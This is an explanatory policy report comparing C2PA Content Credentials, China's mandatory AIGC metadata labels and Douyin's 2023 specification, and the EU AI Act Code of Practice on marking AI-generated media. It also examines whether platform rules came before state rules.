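When someone changes a file in software that supports C2PA, the software adds a new signed record and keeps the old one. The new record lists the earlier file as an "ingredient" and describes each change. A video made from several clips can have an ingredient for each clip, so its history branches.

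A Content Credential can name every generator used to make a file, whereas China's label can name only one. The credential can also include the prompt and reference images, and mark which part of a picture or which seconds of a recording AI changed.

The history can still have gaps. If someone crops a photograph in an app that doesn't support C2PA, nothing records the crop, and the next program that signs the file implicitly attests to the cropped version. A viewer also can't fully recheck an ingredient, because the finished file usually doesn't contain the original image or clip. The viewer has to rely on the editing software's record that it checked the ingredient when the user added it.

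C2PA takes its terms for AI content from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC's "Digital Source Type" property has separate terms for media that a trained model made from scratch, media that someone altered or enhanced with AI, and composites with at least one AI-generated element. A photo could therefore be recorded as enhanced with AI if the photographer used an AI tool to remove noise. C2PA also uses an IPTC term for human edits.

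A company can also put the IPTC term in ordinary metadata, without a signature. The IPTC lists Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google among the companies that use it. When China announced its labeling rules in March 2025, the IPTC took a newspaper summary to mean that companies might have to use IPTC or other embedded metadata. China's national standard instead requires its own AIGC string, so the IPTC term alone is not enough there.

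The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, media organizations and civil society groups, has worked on guidelines for conduct instead of file formats. In February 2023 it published recommendations on synthetic media for toolmakers, creators and distributors. The recommendations distinguish "direct disclosure", which people can see or hear, from "indirect disclosure" in metadata or watermarks, much as China distinguishes explicit from implicit labels. They also cover issues such as the consent of the people depicted. TikTok was one of the first companies to support them, about ten weeks before Douyin published its rules for creators.

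### How often the records survive and reach viewers

A screenshot removes a Content Credential, as it removes China's metadata label. Platforms also remove credentials when they make smaller or more compressed copies of an upload, which C2PA describes as common on social media.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository and give software a way to find it. One way is a watermark with an identifier that leads to the stored record. Another is a fingerprint, a value calculated from the picture or sound, which stays similar after small changes. Because a fingerprint can match the wrong file, C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Both methods are optional, and C2PA doesn't run a central repository, so recovery works only if someone has stored the record and the viewer's software can find the repository that holds it.

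There are few tests of what platforms do with the records. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* posted a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight social media apps. Only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. One video can't give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that platforms may not pass the information on even when an AI company attaches a credential.

In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the written policies of 40 popular social media platforms with services in English. They collected 2,518 web pages from the platforms between April and June 2025 and kept 431 relevant passages. Just over two-thirds of the platforms explicitly described how they govern AI content, and disclosure was one of the most common subjects. The researchers didn't test whether the platforms followed their policies or kept the metadata in uploaded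 files.

TikTok says it has labeled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, in the July 2026 announcement of its seat on the C2PA steering committee (C2PA, 2026). It used Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations. The announcement doesn't break the total down by method or estimate how many AI items TikTok missed, so the figure doesn't show how well Content Credentials work on the platform.

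### C2PA and China's scheme compared

| Point | C2PA | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write a mark | Any software, but only certified products count as trusted | Generation services and distribution platforms must; anyone can with a metadata editor |
| Protection against forgery | Signature and hash required | Optional |
| Edit history | Every step in software that supports the standard | The producer and the latest platform |
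| Content covered | Any supported file, including camera photographs | AI-generated content |
| Identity | The signing product; people only through extensions | The company and an item number, which can lead to the user |
| Duty to show viewers | None | Explicit labels and platform notices |
| Penalties | No fines; a certificate can be revoked | Orders, warnings and app removals under existing law |

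Someone could easily copy China's label string from an AI image into a genuine news photograph. The signature and hash in a Content Credential prevent this forgery, because a copied credential would fail validation when the photograph didn't match the hash.

A forger could still discredit the photograph without breaking any cryptography, by opening it in a certified AI tool, brightening a patch of sky and saving it. The tool would correctly sign a statement that AI had changed the picture. If a platform shortened this to "AI-generated", viewers might dismiss a picture that was almost entirely genuine. The credential could record the exact area that AI changed, but the platform would have to show it.

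People can also use C2PA to support the authenticity of content that AI did not make. A news photographer's camera can sign each picture as it is taken, and the newspaper's software can record later edits. Google (2025), which has added Content Credentials to its Pixel phones, contrasts this approach with sorting images into "AI" and "not AI", the basis of many laws. A photographer can't use China's label to rebut a false accusation of faking a picture.

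C2PA leaves the names of people and organizations out of its core standard to protect privacy, although separate extensions can add them. China's implicit label, by contrast, is partly meant to help the authorities trace users.

C2PA's design leaves some privacy risks. Its records can show when someone took a picture and with what device, which could endanger a person filming police violence. C2PA lets software redact such details, but the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, warns that companies building on the standard could override its privacy guidance. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. Someone who distrusts the Chinese scheme for these reasons would need to know how a company had set up its Content Credentials before preferring them.

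### One video in both systems

Wang Hao's clip of his imaginary Maybach can serve again. Suppose Company A's generator supports both systems.

Company A adds the explicit label and the AIGC string to meet China's rules. To follow C2PA, it signs a record of the time, the generator and the clip's AI origin. C2PA doesn't require any text on the picture.

Wang then trims the clip. If the editing app supports C2PA, it logs the trim as a human edit in a second signed record, which includes the generator's record as an ingredient. The Chinese string has no field for recording the trim, so it stays the same.

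When an ordinary app shortens a video, the Chinese label may last longer than the Content Credential. If the app copies the metadata into the new file, the AIGC string still works because, by default, nothing ties it to the video data. The Content Credential fails the check because the shorter video no longer matches the hash. The hash protects against forgery, but it also makes the credential easier to invalidate by accident. If the app drops all the metadata, both marks are lost.

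When Wang posts the clip in China, the platform must read the string and display a notice. Outside China, C2PA lets the platform decide whether to read the credential and show anything. If a platform compresses the video without signing a new record, its viewers have no valid credential.

If everything works, a Chinese viewer automatically sees a notice that the video is AI-generated. A viewer of the C2PA version may see only a small icon, but can open it to learn which generator made the clip, when it was made, and that someone edited it afterwards. The plain notice would probably have been more useful to the old friends who phoned Wang to ask for loans. A journalist tracing the clip's origin would learn more from the C2PA record.

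### TikTok, Douyin and other Chinese companies

ByteDance has had a part in both systems through TikTok and Douyin. TikTok joined C2PA in May 2024 and was the first major social media platform to support the standard, according to *A step closer to social media consumers*, an announcement by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related group that promotes Content Credentials. Douyin kept its separate scheme.

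On 27 July 2026 TikTok moved from general membership of C2PA to the steering committee. Its software could already read other companies' credentials, and it will now also help guide the standard's technical development, including what the credentials contain. Douyin, by contrast, has to use a format set by the Chinese state.

ByteDance's two apps can therefore handle the same AI video differently. TikTok can label it using the video's Content Credential, while Douyin checks for the AIGC string. If the video has only a Content Credential, the Chinese rules are unclear about what Douyin should do. The video has no implicit label in the required form, but Douyin could treat the credential as a trace of AI generation and mark the video as suspected AI content, even though the credential is a signed statement from the generator that AI made it.

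At least one other Chinese company, the phone maker vivo, belongs to C2PA. In August 2025 it described itself as the first Chinese smartphone brand to join. It presented its membership as part of its camera strategy and promised to make images traceable and verifiable. Membership needn't conflict with the Chinese labeling rules, which don't cover ordinary camera photographs.

### Putting both marks in one file

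A single image can hold both China's AIGC label and C2PA's Content Credentials. TC260's image guide puts the AIGC string in XMP metadata, and C2PA designed Content Credentials to work alongside XMP. The generator would write the AIGC string first and then sign the finished file. The signature would also help protect the string, a safeguard that the Chinese standard leaves optional.

When the file reaches a Chinese platform, the platform must update the string. C2PA's hash normally covers a file's metadata as well as its picture, so this small, legally required change would invalidate the credential. The platform could fix this by signing a new record with the original file as an ingredient. To do so, it would need C2PA software and, for a trusted result, a certificate, neither of which Chinese law requires.

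A company could also copy the Chinese fields into a Content Credential, since C2PA allows custom statements. But it would still have to put the string in ordinary metadata, where Chinese platforms look for it.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The law doesn't specify a format, but a Code of Practice finished in June 2026 gives companies a detailed way to comply. According to the European Commission, six independent experts led the drafting through three rounds of consultation.

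The Code uses the same methods as industry. For images, video, audio and documents, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out two layers of marking:

- **Metadata** must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and, where the system has a clock, a time-stamp.
- **An imperceptible watermark** must be in the content itself, to back up the metadata.

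Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. The drafters accept that these watermarks may be less reliable. A company can use a different technique, or just one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

China made nearly the opposite choice. It leaves the signature and the watermark optional but requires the provider's name, which the Code only encourages companies to record. An unsigned AIGC string would not meet the Code's metadata requirement.

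The EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Transparency requires signatories to use established metadata standards, but its marking measures do not name C2PA. C2PA is an obvious candidate because its records already include signatures and time-stamps. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) links Google's signature to its work on C2PA and its SynthID watermark.

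The watermark has to withstand more than the one in TC260's 2023 guide. Companies must test marking and detection together against compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or copy the marks. They must also provide a way to detect their marks, normally for free.

Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a newspaper, for example, doesn't have to try one company's tool after another. They can adopt a common way of sending queries to the right detector, add a readable marker to the content naming the detector to use, build a shared detector, or find an equivalent solution.

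Platforms have much lighter duties under the Code than in China. Signatories that run a platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata marks, so a platform could remove the signed metadata at upload even if the generator's provider did everything the Code requires. The watermark would remain, but someone would have to run a detector to find it.

A separate part of the Code covers visible labels for deepfakes and certain AI-written texts published by deployers, meaning people and organizations that use AI systems professionally. Its annex provides a common EU icon. Unlike China's Measures, the AI Act doesn't require private individuals to declare every AI video they post for fun.

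Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signing doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reports fines of 3 percent of turnover for breaking the law.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organizations had signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part on machine-readable marks and 219 the part on visible labels, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part on machine-readable marks. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) presented Meta's decision as a continuation of the labeling policy it announced in February 2024.

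The Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed both parts. Neither ByteDance nor TikTok was on the list. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee four months earlier.

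## Did private rules come before state rules?

The Chinese state required labels on some AI content more than three years before Douyin did, but Douyin published a metadata format three months before the official drafters made theirs public. These dates don't establish who influenced whom, because whoever published second may have started writing first, and two organizations following the same law can write similar rules.

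### Four ways to be first

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit poster who, in late 2017, put the faces of female celebrities on performers in adult films. Sheehan found that Chinese state media were covering the topic by August 2018, and in April 2019 Chinese legislators were acting on requests from ministries. Tencent's report on "deep synthesis" came out a year later. On this evidence, Chinese companies and regulators took over the problem of deceptive synthetic media from an American debate, and officials acted on it in public before the companies did.

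Douyin has a stronger claim to being the first to identify a narrower problem, how a platform can recognize AI-generated files from other companies. On 9 May 2023 it called for a single data standard, as Global Times reported that day. This is the earliest known Chinese call for a solution, though someone may have made one earlier in a technical forum that left little public trace.

The state was the first to require labels. The CAC proposed fixed labels for automatically written text in May 2019, and the audio and video provisions made labels compulsory on 1 January 2020, 40 months before Douyin's rules for creators.

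For AI-generated pictures and text, a private rule came first. Douyin required ordinary users to declare them almost 28 months before Article 10 of the 2025 Measures took effect and made this a national duty. Article 10 also requires users to declare with the platform's labeling function, a tool that Douyin and Bilibili already offered. The drafters may have copied a practice that platforms had tried out, or they may have extended the 2019 duty for audio and video to other media.

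Douyin was also the first organization in China known to have published a technical format for labels, on 11 May 2023. TC260 published its draft guide 89 days later. Outside China, C2PA had released its first full standard in January 2022.

A labeling format became common only after the state required one. A year after Douyin published its specification, Feng reported that the industry as a whole had not adopted it. GB 45438-2025, which OCPL describes as China's first mandatory national standard on AI, applies to every public generation service in the country. Its metadata string also appears in files that Chinese tools make for users in Europe. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead found the IPTC's term for AI-made media in a picture from Meta's generator.

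ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, which serves foreign markets and does not have to follow the Chinese rules, leaves out the visible watermark by default, according to OCPL. In China, ByteDance's Dreamina (Jimeng) puts a watermark on free users' output and lets paying users omit it. This comparison covers only one company and only visible marks, but it suggests that ByteDance would label less if the law did not require it.

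### The policy funnel

Companies can influence state rules without issuing any of their own. Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers:

1. **Real-world roots.** Events, technology and economic conditions create a need for policy and limit the options. For labels, these included the face-swapped drama clip and the Zao app.
2. **Xi Jinping and Communist Party ideology.** These determine what counts as a problem. The party's concern with controlling online content made synthetic media an obvious target.
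3. **The "world of ideas".** Scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists debate solutions. Tencent's report belongs here.
4. **Party and state bureaucracies.** Officials turn proposals into rules, with the CAC in the lead so far.

A proposal can move back and forth between the layers several times. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had directed the details of AI rules, and he places most of the activity in the third and fourth layers.

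Companies can also contribute to the fourth layer. The CAC has long controlled online content but has less expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. Some only comment, while others write parts of the text. When first meeting AI companies to discuss their algorithm filings, CAC staff reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language.

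The CAC did not depend on Douyin for a metadata format, because TC260 could call on engineers from research institutes and many other companies. It might still have welcomed a finished format from a company.

Chinese officials call this kind of cooperation "collaborative governance" (协同治理), in which the government works with industry associations, platforms and consumers instead of simply dictating policy. According to Sheehan, the CAC left much to self-regulation from 2015 to 2019, then became more hands-on and sometimes uncompromising from 2020 to 2022. Douyin published its rules soon after this tougher period.

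Sheehan's funnel model is less useful for studying private rules in their own right. He starts with finished state regulations and works backward, so a company's rule matters in the model only if it influenced one of them. But Douyin's rules applied to its creators regardless of what the state did later.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Each of four explanations for the order of events predicts different evidence:

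- **Companies invented the rules and the state adopted them.** The private text should come first, and the official text should repeat details that two designers would be unlikely to choose independently.
- **Companies filled in a duty that the state had set.** Private rules should come after the law, refer to it and supply what it lacks.
- **Companies and the state wrote the rules together.** The same people should appear in both processes, or drafts should pass between them before publication.
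- **Companies acted early because they expected regulation.** Private rules should cluster around official drafts and anticipate what those drafts would require.

Douyin's user rules fit the second explanation best. Douyin based them on the deep synthesis provisions, as the South China Morning Post reported, and its specification supplied a technical format that the provisions lacked. The explanation fits less well where Douyin went beyond the law by requiring users to label pictures and text and asking competitors to share a format.

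*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the state can punish the company for breaking them. In co-regulation, a looser term, the state sets a goal and industry works out the details under supervision. Douyin's rules resemble both, since the deep synthesis provisions required it to publish its own rules. But there is no sign that the CAC approved the text in advance, and creators who broke the rules faced penalties from Douyin.

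Other research deals with companies that act before a law exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves enough that people who want regulation no longer find it worth campaigning for. The paper tested the idea on American data and found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, led companies to cut toxic emissions.

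This mechanism fits Douyin poorly. Douyin could not prevent a duty that was already in force, and if it hoped to prevent an official format, it failed within months. It also had to satisfy officials more than campaigners.

Even so, its parent company had learned how badly official displeasure could hurt its business. In 2017 state media attacked ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, for letting algorithms decide what people read. ByteDance responded in January 2018 with a public event on transparent algorithms, where a senior engineer explained how Toutiao worked. In April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, Neihan Duanzi, which people used to share jokes. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly. Sheehan tells this story to explain the rules on recommendation algorithms,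 but the episode also gave ByteDance a strong reason to comply early and visibly with the next set of rules.

The timing in 2023 is consistent with that motive. Douyin published its rules 28 days after the CAC's draft on generative AI, and a second Global Times report that day presented the two as part of the same effort. Merits & Tree also discussed Douyin's rules in light of existing law and the draft. But the draft added little to the existing labeling duty, so Douyin could have written most of its rules without expecting new requirements.

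Joint writing by companies and state bodies is the hardest explanation to test, because so much of the drafting happens in private. They did work together on the subject. In September 2022, two months before the CAC signed the deep synthesis provisions, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of an online retailer, published *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书*, a white paper on AI-generated content. It covers problems such as false information and advises government, industry and companies. The paper is evidence of joint research, but not of joint rulemaking. No known person or draft connects Douyin's specification with TC260's guide.

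### The three formats compared

Similar formats would be the best evidence that the state borrowed from Douyin. The table compares Douyin's specification with Inside Privacy's summary of TC260's 2023 guide and with the text of the mandatory standard.

| Feature | Douyin specification, May 2023 | TC260 guide, August 2023 | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata keyword | Unknown | AIGC | AIGC |
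| Identity of the generation service | Unknown | `ServiceProvider` | `ContentProducer` |
| Content number | Unknown | `ContentID` | `ProduceID` |
| Date or time | Unknown | `Time` | None |
| Distribution platform | Unknown | None | `ContentPropagator` and `PropagateID` |
| Certainty that AI was involved | Unknown | None | `Label`, with three levels |
| Minimum visible label on images and video | Unknown | 0.3% of the frame or 20 pixels high | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
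| Watermark | Covered, but unclear whether visible or hidden | Hidden watermark required | Hidden watermark optional |

The gaps in Douyin's column limit the comparison. Douyin and TC260 both covered watermarks and metadata, the main known similarity between them. This is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other, because anyone writing a specification for the two labeling duties in the deep synthesis provisions would probably have covered both.

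Other companies were turning to metadata at the same time. Microsoft planned to use C2PA, and Google announced in May 2023 that it would attach metadata to every picture its AI tools made. Merits & Tree covered both plans and described effective marking of AI content as a general consensus.

The basic metadata fields aren't distinctive either, because any record of origin needs to identify the maker and the item. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* points to general content identifiers in the IPTC's own standard and in Dublin Core, a vocabulary from the 1990s for describing documents. Dublin Core also has elements for a creator, a publisher and a date. The keyword "AIGC" was also common industry shorthand, and the white paper of September 2022 used it in its title.

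More arbitrary details would be better evidence, because two teams would be unlikely to choose them independently. Examples are the guide's rule that a watermark must survive in any area of at least 384 by 384 pixels, the awkward English of `ProduceID` and `ContentPropagator` in the standard, and the instruction that a generation service should first fill in the distribution fields with its own details. Douyin posted its specification on its public rules site, so an archived copy could show whether it contained these details.

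On the other hand, if Douyin's field names turn out to differ from the standard's, that would prove little, because TC260 could still have learned from Douyin's design. TC260 wrote the 2023 guide and worked on the 2025 standard, so the guide very probably informed the standard. Yet the standard renamed the guide's provider and content-number fields and dropped the time field.

### Evidence for and against company influence

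Tencent is the clearest case of a company contributing something that ended up in a state rule, but what it contributed was a name.

Douyin's strongest claim to have influenced the state rules concerns what platforms do with metadata. Article 6 of the 2025 Measures requires platforms to check metadata first. The drafters could have taken this idea from Douyin's appeal, but they could also have taken it from C2PA, which had built its standard around a similar idea.

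TC260's draft came out three months after the Douyin specification, so the committee had time to read the specification and borrow from it. But TC260's drafters may already have been at work in May. If ByteDance had staff in the working group, they could have told Douyin about the official plans, and those plans would then have influenced the specification.

The evidence against a private origin is much stronger for the duty to label than for the format of the labels, because state rules came earlier and Douyin itself relied on them. Article 1 of the 2025 Measures, in AGORA's translation, also names state laws and rules as the basis for the Measures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A legal text normally cites its legal authority and would have no reason to mention a platform's specification even if the drafters had used one.

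Few companies are known to have used Douyin's metadata format, which also weakens the case that it shaped the state standard. If Kuaishou, Tencent and Alibaba had all been writing Douyin's metadata into their files by August 2023, TC260 would have had a practical reason to keep the format. With so few known users, the committee could choose new fields without forcing many companies to rebuild working software.

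Platforms may still set rules before the state does on other AI issues. OCPL describes them as semi-independent regulators whose rules depend partly on their business interests. From January to April 2026, Xiaohongshu handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 automated accounts run by AI. It also published its own proposal for governing AI. OCPL considers these measures well beyond what the state requires and attributes them to Xiaohongshu's reliance on contact between real people. If national rules on AI-run accounts follow, researchers could compare them with Xiaohongshu's earlier proposal.

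### The order of events in Europe

In the European Union, the industry format had a much longer head start. C2PA's standard was more than four years old when experts finished the EU's Code of Practice, and TikTok had used it for two years, since the launch reported in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials* (Goldman, 2024).

European authorities were also working on labels during those years. On 11 May 2023, the day Douyin published its specification, two committees of the European Parliament approved a draft of the AI Act that would have required generative models to disclose AI-made content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes the European Commission's election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission recommends that the largest platforms clearly mark deceptive AI-generated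 images, audio and video, and keep the label on when other users share the content on the same platform.

The content of the Code doesn't prove that its drafters borrowed from C2PA. The Code encourages companies to record the AI system and its provider, the time, and the type of change made to an existing file. C2PA's records can hold all of this, but so could many other formats. The required digital signature is stronger evidence of borrowing, but signatures are a standard way to protect data.

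Companies in Europe can still use C2PA's format to help meet the Code's metadata requirement. In China, companies must write the AIGC string whatever other format they use. The outcomes may have differed because C2PA had hundreds of members and a public standard, while Douyin was asking its competitors to adopt a format it had written alone. C2PA also had far more time to find users before officials wrote detailed rules. Another possible reason is that the EU requires marks to perform well, whereas China prescribes the exact string. All three differences favored C2PA, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered most.

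Douyin published its format under a duty that the state had already set, so a company that publishes the first format has not necessarily invented the duty. Private formats also came before official ones under two very different political systems, so Douyin's publishing first doesn't by itself show unusual corporate power in China. But two cases can't show how often governments adopt private formats, especially since officials eventually wrote detailed rules in both. A fair estimate would have to include private formats that governments ignored.
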